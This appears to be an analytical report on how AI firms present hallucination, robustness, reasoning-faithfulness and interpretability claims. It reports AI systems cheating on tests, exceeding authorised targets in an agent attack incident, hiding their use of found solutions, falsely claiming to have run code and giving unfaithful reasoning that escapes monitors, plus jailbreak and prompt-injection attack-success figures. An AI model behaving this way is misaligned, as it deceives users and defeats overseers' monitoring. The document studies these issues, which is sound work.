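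Artificial Analysis nevertheless found that OpenAI had made progress, as the new model hallucinated little more than half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol and was four points more accurate. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the independent testers Artificial Analysis and Vals AI saw no major advance overall, but it lists the fall in hallucinations among the model's strengths. OpenAI did not build its sales message on this improvement. At launch it promised "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" in demanding professional work, a claim too vague to test. Perhaps it preferred its own measure, or didn't have the outside result yet. But advertising the fall from 92% to 51% would also have meant disclosing that the hallucination rate was still 51%.

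Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 59% in November. The model may have got worse, or the new questions may explain the difference. None of the section headings in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions factual accuracy. That is weak evidence of concealment, because OpenAI also had good news to report about accuracy. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got more of the factual questions right than Astra.

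Google's figures have changed the most. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Gemini 3 Pro first for accuracy, but found a hallucination rate of 88%. Less than a year later, Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11%.

That caution comes with fewer correct answers. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, so it got 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Anthropic could therefore advertise more correct answers, and Google could advertise far fewer false ones. Fable might suit someone collecting ideas to check later, but a pharmacist would surely prefer Carbon.

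These are tests of recall, and a product that can search the web may do better. Artificial Analysis also has business ties to the firms it ranks. In November 2026 it launched a different test in partnership with Google DeepMind, which develops the two Gemini models in the table. Developers could train their models on the hallucination test's published questions, so Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private. Across 86 models, average scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points, which gives little sign that such training has distorted the results.

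### Do benchmarks make models guess?

In the September 2025 paper behind its research summary, OpenAI attributes hallucination largely to tests. Part of the explanation is statistical. A model learns from text which statements are likely, but for an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday, the text may contain nothing that distinguishes the true date from a false one, so some errors are unavoidable if the model has to answer. The rest of the explanation covers why later training fails to remove these errors.

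Under the usual scoring, a guess can gain a point and never lose one. If a wrong answer instead costs k points, a model with a probability p of being right can expect a gain from guessing of

p − k(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of three points, it should be more than 75% sure. The net score that Artificial Analysis publishes is the one-point case.

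Most well-known tests have no penalty for wrong answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight such tests, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI argues in its paper that adding more hallucination tests will not help much while these benchmarks dominate the rankings, and that the existing benchmarks should be scored differently.

Suppose the developer of the model with 600 right answers, 240 wrong ones and 160 abstentions trains it to guess instead of abstaining, and a quarter of the 160 guesses are right. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 64%, which improves its score on an ordinary benchmark. But the other 120 guesses are wrong, so the model now has 360 wrong answers and no abstentions, and its hallucination rate by the strictest measure rises from 60% to 100%. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its overall ranking and the avoidance of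 hallucination 5%, so the model would gain 0.4 points for accuracy and lose two for hallucination.

One objection to OpenAI's argument is that it shifts the blame from companies to tests. Developers decide which tests to train for and how readily their models abstain. Under the same scoring, the rates in the table range from 4% to 92%, and OpenAI had already built a small model that abstained on about half the questions in a test. Benchmarks cannot explain why one company released a cautious model and another did not.

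Overconfidence may also have a more directly commercial cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, so models learn to sound sure. Customers probably prefer them too. A company that leaves its chatbot overconfident because users like it that way has made a product decision, and better benchmarks would not change that preference.

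OpenAI has also kept using the tests its researchers criticised. The results table in its GPT-6 Astra post includes Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, a version of GPQA. OpenAI has a good defence, because the theory of disclosure predicts that buyers would suspect a poor score if one firm dropped these tests on its own. That is a reason for all the companies to change together, roughly as the paper asks. The paper's argument is a persuasive account of the pressure on every developer, but it is much less convincing as an excuse for any single company.

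### Published resistance figures

Robustness figures depend even more on the conditions of the test, because the attacker can change too. OpenAI told the public that GPT-6 Astra was "significantly more robust than its predecessors". The system card supports this with a test of prompt injection through material an agent reads, in which resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenth of what it was.

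A customer still needs to know how many attempts an attacker gets. If every attempt has an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19% after 100 attempts and 88% after 1,000. For the older model, it would be 98% after 100. Real attackers drop what fails and build on what works, so their attempts are not independent and the true figures could be higher. OpenAI does report how results change with the number of attempts in another test in the card, which covers jailbreaks (attempts to get forbidden help from a model). The model passes that test only if it resists every attempt, which is a harder and more useful standard.

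OpenAI used the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train Astra against prompt injection and to test it. A good score on that test is therefore weak evidence that Astra can resist attackers it wasn't trained against. For one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI addressed this problem by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks that the researchers adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Astra was not among the systems tested, so the results do not show that OpenAI's 99.79% is wrong, but they do show that similarly reassuring figures have failed to hold up against new attackers.

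Test conditions can also make a product look worse than it is. OpenAI discloses that it ran its jailbreak tests without the additional safeguards that protect the product in normal use. Its test of how often models cause harm while operating a computer shows how much safeguards can change the results. Without them, GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of 22.0%, about nine times GPT-6 Astra's 2.4%. With an automatic review of the model's actions switched on, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%, a little more than a twofold difference. OpenAI published both sets of figures. The results without safeguards are better for comparing the models, while those with the review are more useful for deciding whether to pay for an upgrade.

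The same table lists a 9.5% failure rate for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, measured without safeguards. OpenAI says it ran every company's model in the same general-purpose setup to make the comparison fair. This is fair to the models, but customers buy them with safeguards, and the table has no failure rate for Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on.

On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how models cope with unfamiliar environments, the setup made a still larger difference. OpenAI's launch post gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 99.9% in its opening paragraph. Forlini reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, confirmed that result with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models but got 63% with its standard one. OpenAI says in a footnote that it changed two settings to match real use more closely, and that the changes do not specifically target this test. That may be true, and 63% was still well above every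 other public model's score. But a buyer who expects 99.9% regardless of the surrounding software would be disappointed.

A model with no failures in a test may still fail in use. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in an incident connected with a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then designed a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI told customers that they could "delegate tasks with greater confidence". The drop from 48% to zero is far too large to be chance. But a model that passes 100 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and that limit applies only to situations like those in the test. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures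 does not establish reliability across settings.

### Agents that cheat on tests

A model can also get a good score by cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic all used shortcuts or prohibited actions on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%.

AISI, the UK institute that ran the tests, uses the word "cheating" without implying that a model meant to deceive anyone. It warns that cheating can make a test overstate a model's abilities, and can mislead users when success is hard to check. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, adds that cheating makes comparisons unfair because it penalises models that follow the purpose of the instructions. A developer that publishes a test score without checking how the model earned it may therefore be advertising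 a result the model got by cheating.

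## Interpretability and faithfulness: experiments and product claims

Developers can sometimes catch a model cheating on a test by reading its chain of thought. Customers can check an ordinary answer the same way if the product shows them the reasoning. Both checks work only if the chain of thought is faithful. Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, so they introduce a known influence on the model's answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

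### The hint experiment

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to the hinted answer, then used another language model to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question. The researcher then adds that a Stanford chemistry professor believes the answer is D, and the model answers D. Its explanation is unfaithful if it derives D from the properties of acids without mentioning the professor, and faithful, at least about the hint, if it includes something like "the professor is probably right". If the model stays with B or switches to A, the run doesn't count, because there is no sign that it followed the hint.

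The experiment can understate or overstate how faithful a model's explanation is. When a model is uncertain, almost any added sentence may change its answer, so it may choose D by chance and have no reason to mention the professor. An explanation can also mention the professor but omit something else that influenced the answer.

The best-known version is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They tested two models with six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata and an answer supposedly obtained without permission. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily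 more honest. Chen and colleagues also looked at models that had learned in training to exploit such hints for reward, and these models mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

Anthropic published a worse result for its own product than for a competitor's. A firm that chose its research only to help sales would probably not have done this, although few customers read research papers.

Other researchers have since obtained very different rates. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used a similar test and found that reasoning models were much more open than older ones.

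| Study | Model | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek's non-reasoning model | 7% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |
| Young | GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 84.9% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (ByteDance) | 39.7% |

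The three rates at which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints, 39%, 59% and 74.8%, are not directly comparable because Young's hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, the judges used different criteria, and the model may have changed between the studies. The judging method alone can make a large difference. When Young reassessed the same answers by searching for keywords and then asking three other models about the unclear cases, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 94.8%. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that the model acknowledges 95% of hints, and a critic could cite 39%.

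The acknowledgment rate also doesn't measure how often hints change a model's answers. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3% of the hints that influenced it, far more than Seed-1.6-Flash. But hints changed Qwen's answers about twice as often, so both models followed a hint without acknowledging it in about one in seven hinted runs. A customer worried about hidden influences would have little reason to prefer either model.

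The models Young tested were most likely to acknowledge hints that involved breaking rules, including 79.4% of those based on unauthorised access. They acknowledged only 53.9% of hints giving a professor's opinion and 35.5% of those telling the model it had given the same answer before. The lower rates are a problem for ordinary use, because customers tell chatbots what they or their experts think far more often than they supply answers obtained without authorisation.

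*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, without planted hints that might seem artificial. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and justifies each answer with a different argument. Reasoning models did this less than other models, but still did it sometimes.

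### Influences that agents pick up

Business customers increasingly use agents that read email, documents and web pages, where it may be harder to notice what influenced an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model could learn the user's politics from the request itself or from material a software tool had fetched. Some versions plainly summarized the user's views, while others provided raw material, such as an email chain, from which the model had to infer them.

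The researchers looked at answers that took the user's side and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. If F is the share of answers that follow the user's preference and R is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision, the share of silently tailored answers is

F × (1 − R)

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning mentions it in 60% of those, then 20% of all answers follow the preference with no mention of it in the reasoning. On all 15 models, this share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the preference came through a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

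Gema and colleagues also used a separate OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to detect tailored answers from eight of the models. It ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It did nearly as well from the answers alone. Adding the reasoning helped by one or two percentage points when the preference was in the request, and made no detectable difference when the preference came through a tool. A company that pays for access to an agent's reasoning to supervise it may therefore gain little, at least for detecting this kind of influence.

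When the models in this experiment don't mention an influence in their notes, they aren't necessarily concealing it. People rarely note that they write differently to a friend than to a judge, and the models may be following the same convention. Either way, a supervisor who relies on the notes will miss the influence.

All 15 of these models and all 12 of Young's are open-weight, so anyone can download them and read their full reasoning. The developers of many leading commercial models hide the reasoning, so outsiders cannot run the same experiment on those models and depend on what the developers publish.

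In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic published a related result for Claude Mythos 5.1. It gave the model coding tasks whose solutions were already in the files, for example in an earlier version of the code. Anthropic reported that the model used such a solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time, though the sample was small and some earlier Claude models did worse. The test covered the model's final message, which is the part most customers read. The card's opening summary omits this result, although it includes others that are just as awkward, such as the finding that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models.

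Developers rely on the chain of thought to supervise agents. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, OpenAI describes its models' difficulty controlling their reasoning text as "reassuring for AI safety". The argument is reasonable, because a model that cannot control what it writes while reasoning will find it hard to hide a plan there, but it holds only as long as models have this difficulty. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its own reasoning text, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

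### Hidden and summarised reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and decided not to show users the raw chain of thought. ChatGPT users saw a model-written summary instead. OpenAI's stated reasons in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) were user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the chain of thought.

For monitoring, OpenAI wanted to read the model's reasoning for signs that it was, for instance, manipulating a user. This works only if the model is free to write such things down, so OpenAI could not train it to keep its reasoning polite or compliant. Reasoning without this training may contain offensive or dangerous text, which OpenAI did not want to show users, so it hid the reasoning. If it had shown the text, customer complaints would probably have pushed it towards the training it wanted to avoid.

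This is a good argument for hiding the reasoning from the general public. It is weaker for business customers, who had paid for the unfiltered text and could agree to see it. Willison points out in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that OpenAI billed software developers for the hidden reasoning. Developers did not even get the summary, according to Asimov Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*.

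Protection from copying explains their treatment better. A competitor can train its own model on another model's reasoning, and business access is the easiest way to collect large amounts of it. OpenAI also warned some users that they could lose access for trying to extract the reasoning. It still published full chains of thought in the launch post for several difficult problems it chose. These few examples are of little use to a competitor but are good publicity for the model.

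OpenAI named competitive advantage as a reason for hiding the model's reasoning text, so its commercial motive is explicit. There is little evidence that it also wanted to hide unfaithful reasoning. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that the hidden text would let it "read the mind" of the model, "assuming it is faithful and legible". With that condition, which is easy to miss, OpenAI conceded that the reasoning might be neither.

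Competition later pushed firms both to show their models' reasoning and to hide it. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with its full reasoning visible, and the following month OpenAI began to show more detailed summaries. Anthropic displayed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the model's launch in February, with a warning that the text might not reflect how the model reached its answers. By May it had switched to summaries for the longer reasoning of its Claude 4 models, and developers who wanted the raw text had to contact its sales team. Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries the same month, and developers who had used the raw text to find errors complained.

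A fear of copying explains Anthropic's arrangement better than a wish to hide faults does. Vetting customers before sharing the text with them can limit copying, but a firm worried about what the text reveals would want to keep it from those customers too. Anthropic had also just published the 25% figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Why a summary can pass for an explanation

A user who reads a summary of a model's reasoning may miss something that influenced the answer, either because the model left it out of its reasoning or because the summary omitted it. If, for example, the reasoning mentions an influence 75% of the time and the summary keeps 60% of those mentions, the user learns of the influence only 45% of the time. A second model usually writes the summary from the reasoning text alone, so it cannot restore what the first model left out, but it can remove false starts and contradictions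 that might have made a reader suspicious.

Young compared how often models mention a hint in their reasoning and in their final answers. A keyword search found a mention in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but the prompt asked them to select exactly one answer, so many of them may just have been brief. Either way, someone who sees only GPT-OSS-120B's answer would not learn about a hint that its reasoning almost always mentions.

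Vendors have a good reason to summarize a model's chain of thought. In Young's experiment, one small model produced a median of 3,818 tokens (words or parts of words) for a single multiple-choice question, and few people would read that much. This explains why a product shows a summary, but not why it would present the summary as the model's "thinking" without a warning. A one-line warning that the text may omit what influenced the answer would be easy to add. Its absence is still weak evidence of a sales motive, because designers dislike warnings for many reasons, and a displayed explanation may affect users' trust in ways the vendor has not measured.

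Source citations raise a similar problem. The cited source may not support the claim, as happened with some citations in the tests of legal research tools. Even when the source does support the claim, the model may have answered from what it learned in training and then attached a page that happens to agree. To find out, a tester would have to remove the page or change what it says, and see whether the answer changes.

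In January 2025 Anthropic introduced Citations, a feature that it said gives references to the "exact sentences and passages" that Claude "uses to generate responses". The software can guarantee that a quoted passage is in the customer's document, but matching text cannot establish the causal claim that Claude used the passage to generate the answer.

Most customers can accept citations that don't show what caused the model's answer. A lawyer needs to know whether a judgment supports the argument, and can check by reading it, however the model found it. The cause matters more when a company has to explain a decision it has already made, such as why its software rejected a job applicant. A citation to the applicant's CV would look like the reason, even if something else in the file had caused the rejection.

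Asking a model to name its sources doesn't solve the problem. Gema and colleagues instructed their models to attribute every relevant piece of information and state how it shaped the answer. The gap in openness between preferences from tools and preferences in direct requests narrowed for seven of the 15 models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the request.

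A model can also depart from a source while its reasoning looks responsible. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes tests that instructed models to stick to a source. When GPT-4o failed, its reasoning typically discussed the document's structure and never mentioned that it was overriding the instruction. Claude's reasoning more often replaced the task with a safety assessment. A supervisor who read only that reasoning, without the original instruction, would think the model had been careful and would not know that it had done a different task.

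### Interpretability: the ambition

Interpretability research offers a way around these problems because it does not have to rely on what the model writes. The best-known statement of this ambition is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025 by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei. He compares the goal to an MRI scanner that would find a wide range of faults in a model, including a tendency to deceive and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. He writes that Anthropic aims for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

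Readers can easily mistake that goal for a forecast, and its nearer date makes a better headline. In the same essay, Amodei says he expects a later date and would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, which means 2030 to 2035.

Amodei is also frank about how little Anthropic had found. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. They hope each feature will correspond to an idea people can recognise. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for music that expresses discontent. Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3% of them.

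Even with that figure, a buyer can't tell what share of the model's behaviour Anthropic could explain. Some features matter in nearly every answer and others almost never, and a list of features doesn't show how they work together. Anthropic had traced a small number of these combinations, called circuits, and Amodei expects there are millions.

### Results at Google DeepMind

A month before the essay appeared, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had reported disappointing results with the same method. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders found the concepts a model uses, the features should help with a practical task. They tested this by trying to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open-weight model from Google. To make the task realistic, they included jailbreaks of kinds that were not in the detector's training data, and harmless requests that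 looked harmful.

The competing method was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. Researchers fit the weights using labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests. The probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 features could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on new kinds of request. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

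Smith and colleagues gave fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of this and similar findings elsewhere. They did not call the method useless; it had helped them notice, for example, that their harmful and harmless examples accidentally differed in formatting.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the experiment tested, arguing that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not beat a linear probe, since a probe can detect a concept very well without explaining anything. On this view, the result is mainly evidence that interpretability of any kind rarely beats simpler tools, rather than evidence against sparse autoencoders in particular. That would still be bad news for anyone selling interpretability. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that the team had changed its mind because of many results together, and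 that such a large gap suggested the method had failed to find the right concepts.

People can also mistake readable labels for understanding. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders often get similar interpretability scores on trained models and on models with random weights. A random model has learned nothing, so a high score by itself cannot show that the features explain what a trained model is doing.

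DeepMind's report is evidence that firms sometimes publish failures, even when their own researchers have invested heavily in the method. But interpretability was less a part of Google's public identity than of Anthropic's, so Google also had less to lose.

### Interpretability in system cards

By 2026 Anthropic was using a newer method, natural language autoencoders, in its system cards. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have carried much of the activation's information.

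They measure accuracy as

1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 100 and the reconstruction gives 30, the score is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8. These scores refer only to the variation in activations at one layer of the network, though a company could easily advertise them as explaining 60% to 80% of what a model does. The score also doesn't require the description to be true. The researchers found that descriptions often contained false details, such as the name of a king whom the text never mentioned, although the general theme was usually right.

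The researchers tested some descriptions of the model's activations by intervening in the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description to refer to a mouse instead. Converting the edited text back into an activation changed the rhyme about half the time. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using, but the method is far from reliable.

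The descriptions have already proved useful. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English requests. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired English questions with untranslated answers in other languages.

For the September 2026 card, Anthropic applied the method to conversations that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1. In one case the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that "in my runs" the second version won decisively, though it could not run code. The description of its activations included the words "never actually ran it in the session". In other cases the model reasoned at length about whether to do something harmful, although its activations suggested that it had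 already decided. The hint experiments can detect this kind of unfaithful reasoning only from the model's outputs.

Anyone could have discovered the false claim about the game by noticing that the model had no tools for running code. The method adds evidence that the model knew the claim was false, but this is harder to verify because the descriptions often contain invented details. Anthropic gives no overall rate for these behaviours, and readers cannot work one out from a selection of flagged conversations. Anthropic concludes that none of the behaviours indicates a significant misalignment concern. That may be right, but chosen examples support the conclusion less well than a random sample would.

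The Cambridge cosmologist Peiris (2026) raises a related objection to the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used one set of tools to look for emotion-like states in the model and another to identify other features, but did not report results from both for the episodes that mattered most. Readers cannot tell whether an emotion-like state caused the model to misbehave or whether something more complicated happened that the tools recorded in emotional terms. Anthropic could settle much of this by applying both sets of tools to the same episodes.

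Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes a field that is becoming exciting again after older methods, including attempts at lie detection, generally failed to beat simpler ones. Scientific optimism could therefore plausibly explain Anthropic's claims. Amodei says that Anthropic made interpretability central at its founding in 2021, well before it had a product to sell. But so far the researchers have reported a tool that produces good leads for an investigation, whereas the 2027 goal is a tool that reliably finds most problems.

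### "Explainable" and "transparent" products

In his essay, Amodei is also open about the commercial value of the research. He writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to create a "unique advantage", especially in industries that pay a premium for explanations. He mentions mortgage lending, where lenders must legally be able to explain their decisions, and tells competitors who dislike the prospect to invest in interpretability themselves. The trade press quickly took up the idea. VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* presented the research to business readers as part of what sets Anthropic apart, though companies that bought Claude at the time did not get reliable explanations of its answers.

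Other vendors have called narrower products "explainable." Google Cloud has sold a service called Vertex Explainable AI, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. One of its methods uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. For example, a lending model might give an average applicant a 30% chance of approval. Adding only Maria's income raises that to 50%, adding only her credit history raises it to 40%, and adding both raises it to 80%. Income adds 20 points if it is added first and 40 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 30 points. The same calculation gives her credit history 20 points, and the two values add up to the full rise from 30% to 80%.

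This explanation is real but limited. It could help a lender tell Maria which factors counted most, but the numbers depend on whom the lender treats as the average applicant, and they don't show whether the model uses income sensibly. Google warned in its documentation that these figures alone cannot establish that a model is fair or sound. Google designed the service for models that sort cases or predict numbers, but a manager who knows only its name could easily assume that the same kind of explanation exists for a chatbot.

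IBM has promoted watsonx.governance as a way to make a company's use of AI transparent and explainable. Much of the product consists of records and monitoring, such as who approved a model, which data it used and whether its accuracy has fallen. This information would be valuable to an auditor, and providing it is transparency in an ordinary sense. But it describes how the company manages the model and doesn't make a language model any easier to interpret.

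These names are too old and too widely used to be good evidence of deception. Researchers used the term "explainable AI" for methods like Google's before most businesses had heard of language models, and vendors kept it. The risk to buyers has grown because the products have changed. When a bank used a formula with 20 inputs, Shapley values could give it a fair account of each decision. If it now asks a language model to read the whole application, including letters and bank statements, the model can write a fluent paragraph of reasons, but the hint experiments give the bank little basis for assuming that the decision was based on those reasons.

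## How people read safety claims and warnings

A warning or an explanation protects customers only if it changes what they do with a false answer. Experiments on warnings and explanations measure up to three outcomes: stated trust (what people say about a system), reliance (what they do with its answers), and willingness to buy, which matters most directly to the seller. A label can change one of these without changing the others.

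### What models know and what people think they know

Researchers can calculate how confident a language model is in an answer from the probability it assigns to each word it writes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the model's confidence with people's confidence in the same answers. The 301 US participants each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's confidence.

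If people are 90% sure of a group of answers and only 60% are right, their confidence is off by 30 points. For GPT-3.5, the average error was 26 points for people who read its ordinary explanations and 10 points for the model's own probabilities. For the newer GPT-4o, the two errors were close, at 16.5 and 14 points. But people were still poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each from GPT-4o, they were more confident in the right one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's own probabilities were higher for the right answer 78% of the time.

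Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but no better at judging whether it was right. They scored 54% on the same test with long explanations and 57% with a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". One possible cause is that people who rate answers during training prefer detailed ones as well as confident ones, though the experiment did not test this.

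### General warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the warning that ChatGPT's users see. They gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After students chose one, they were given an argument for the other, attributed to ChatGPT. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

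The title is stronger than this result supports. The students largely ignored the advice anyway, so a warning could do little to reduce their reliance on it. The estimate is also imprecise, as the data are consistent with a warning either halving or doubling the odds of changing a diagnosis. The cases were ambiguous too, so following the advice was not necessarily a mistake.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found a benefit in one of two tasks. They recruited 400 people, who answered logic questions from a law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group's advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". Among participants who had at first disagreed with the advice, the results were:

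| | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No disclaimer | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |

The ratio between the two columns rose from 1.17 to 1.62, a difference that chance alone would produce about 4% of the time. The disclaimer did not significantly improve this ratio when people estimated quantities, such as the number of jellybeans in a picture. Since the researchers tested three interventions on two tasks, one result this strong is only modest evidence that disclaimers work.

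The largest of these experiments concerns flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot told to take their side. Some saw no label, and some saw only "This chatbot is AI, not human", which had no detectable effect. Others saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one version of the warning also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

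These explicit warnings lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who saw one would report less trust than a randomly chosen person who saw no label about 53% to 55% of the time. Participants' belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, and they became no more willing to repair the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the labels change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence. However, the 0.09 fall in participants' belief that they were right is nearly as large as the 0.11 fall in trust, though only the fall in trust was statistically significant, so the labels may have had a small effect on both.

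Trust and reliance often go together. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.78 between users' trust and their tendency to accept wrong advice. These correlations are based on averages at each level of trust, which hide much of the variation between individuals. They also do not show that reducing trust would reduce reliance.

A label may fail because it tells people what they already know. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people discussed policy issues with a chatbot. Of those who saw no label, 98% still knew they were talking to an AI. But telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its persuasiveness. A customer's memory of a warning is also weak evidence that they saw it, since 29.5% of the people without a label said they had seen one.

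*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. In one study, these descriptions helped people detect errors in three kinds of task.

### Why a warning can satisfy a lawyer and change nothing

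A company's lawyer wants proof that the company told customers about a risk, and a visible warning provides it even if nobody acts on the warning. Blanchard and colleagues illustrate the limits of this protection with the case of Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal held responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer.

A warning changes behaviour only if the user doubts the particular answer, checks it, finds the error and acts on what they found. If a warning made half of users doubt a false answer, 40% of those users checked it, and 60% of the checks revealed the error, only 12% of users would avoid the false answer.

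Ignoring a general warning can also be sensible. If five of 100 answers are wrong, each error costs the user $20, and each check takes $1.50 worth of time, then checking everything costs $150 and saves at most $100. If the product instead marked ten answers as doubtful, including four of the five wrong ones, the user could spend $15 to save $80. "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to all 100 answers, so it doesn't help the user choose which ones to check.

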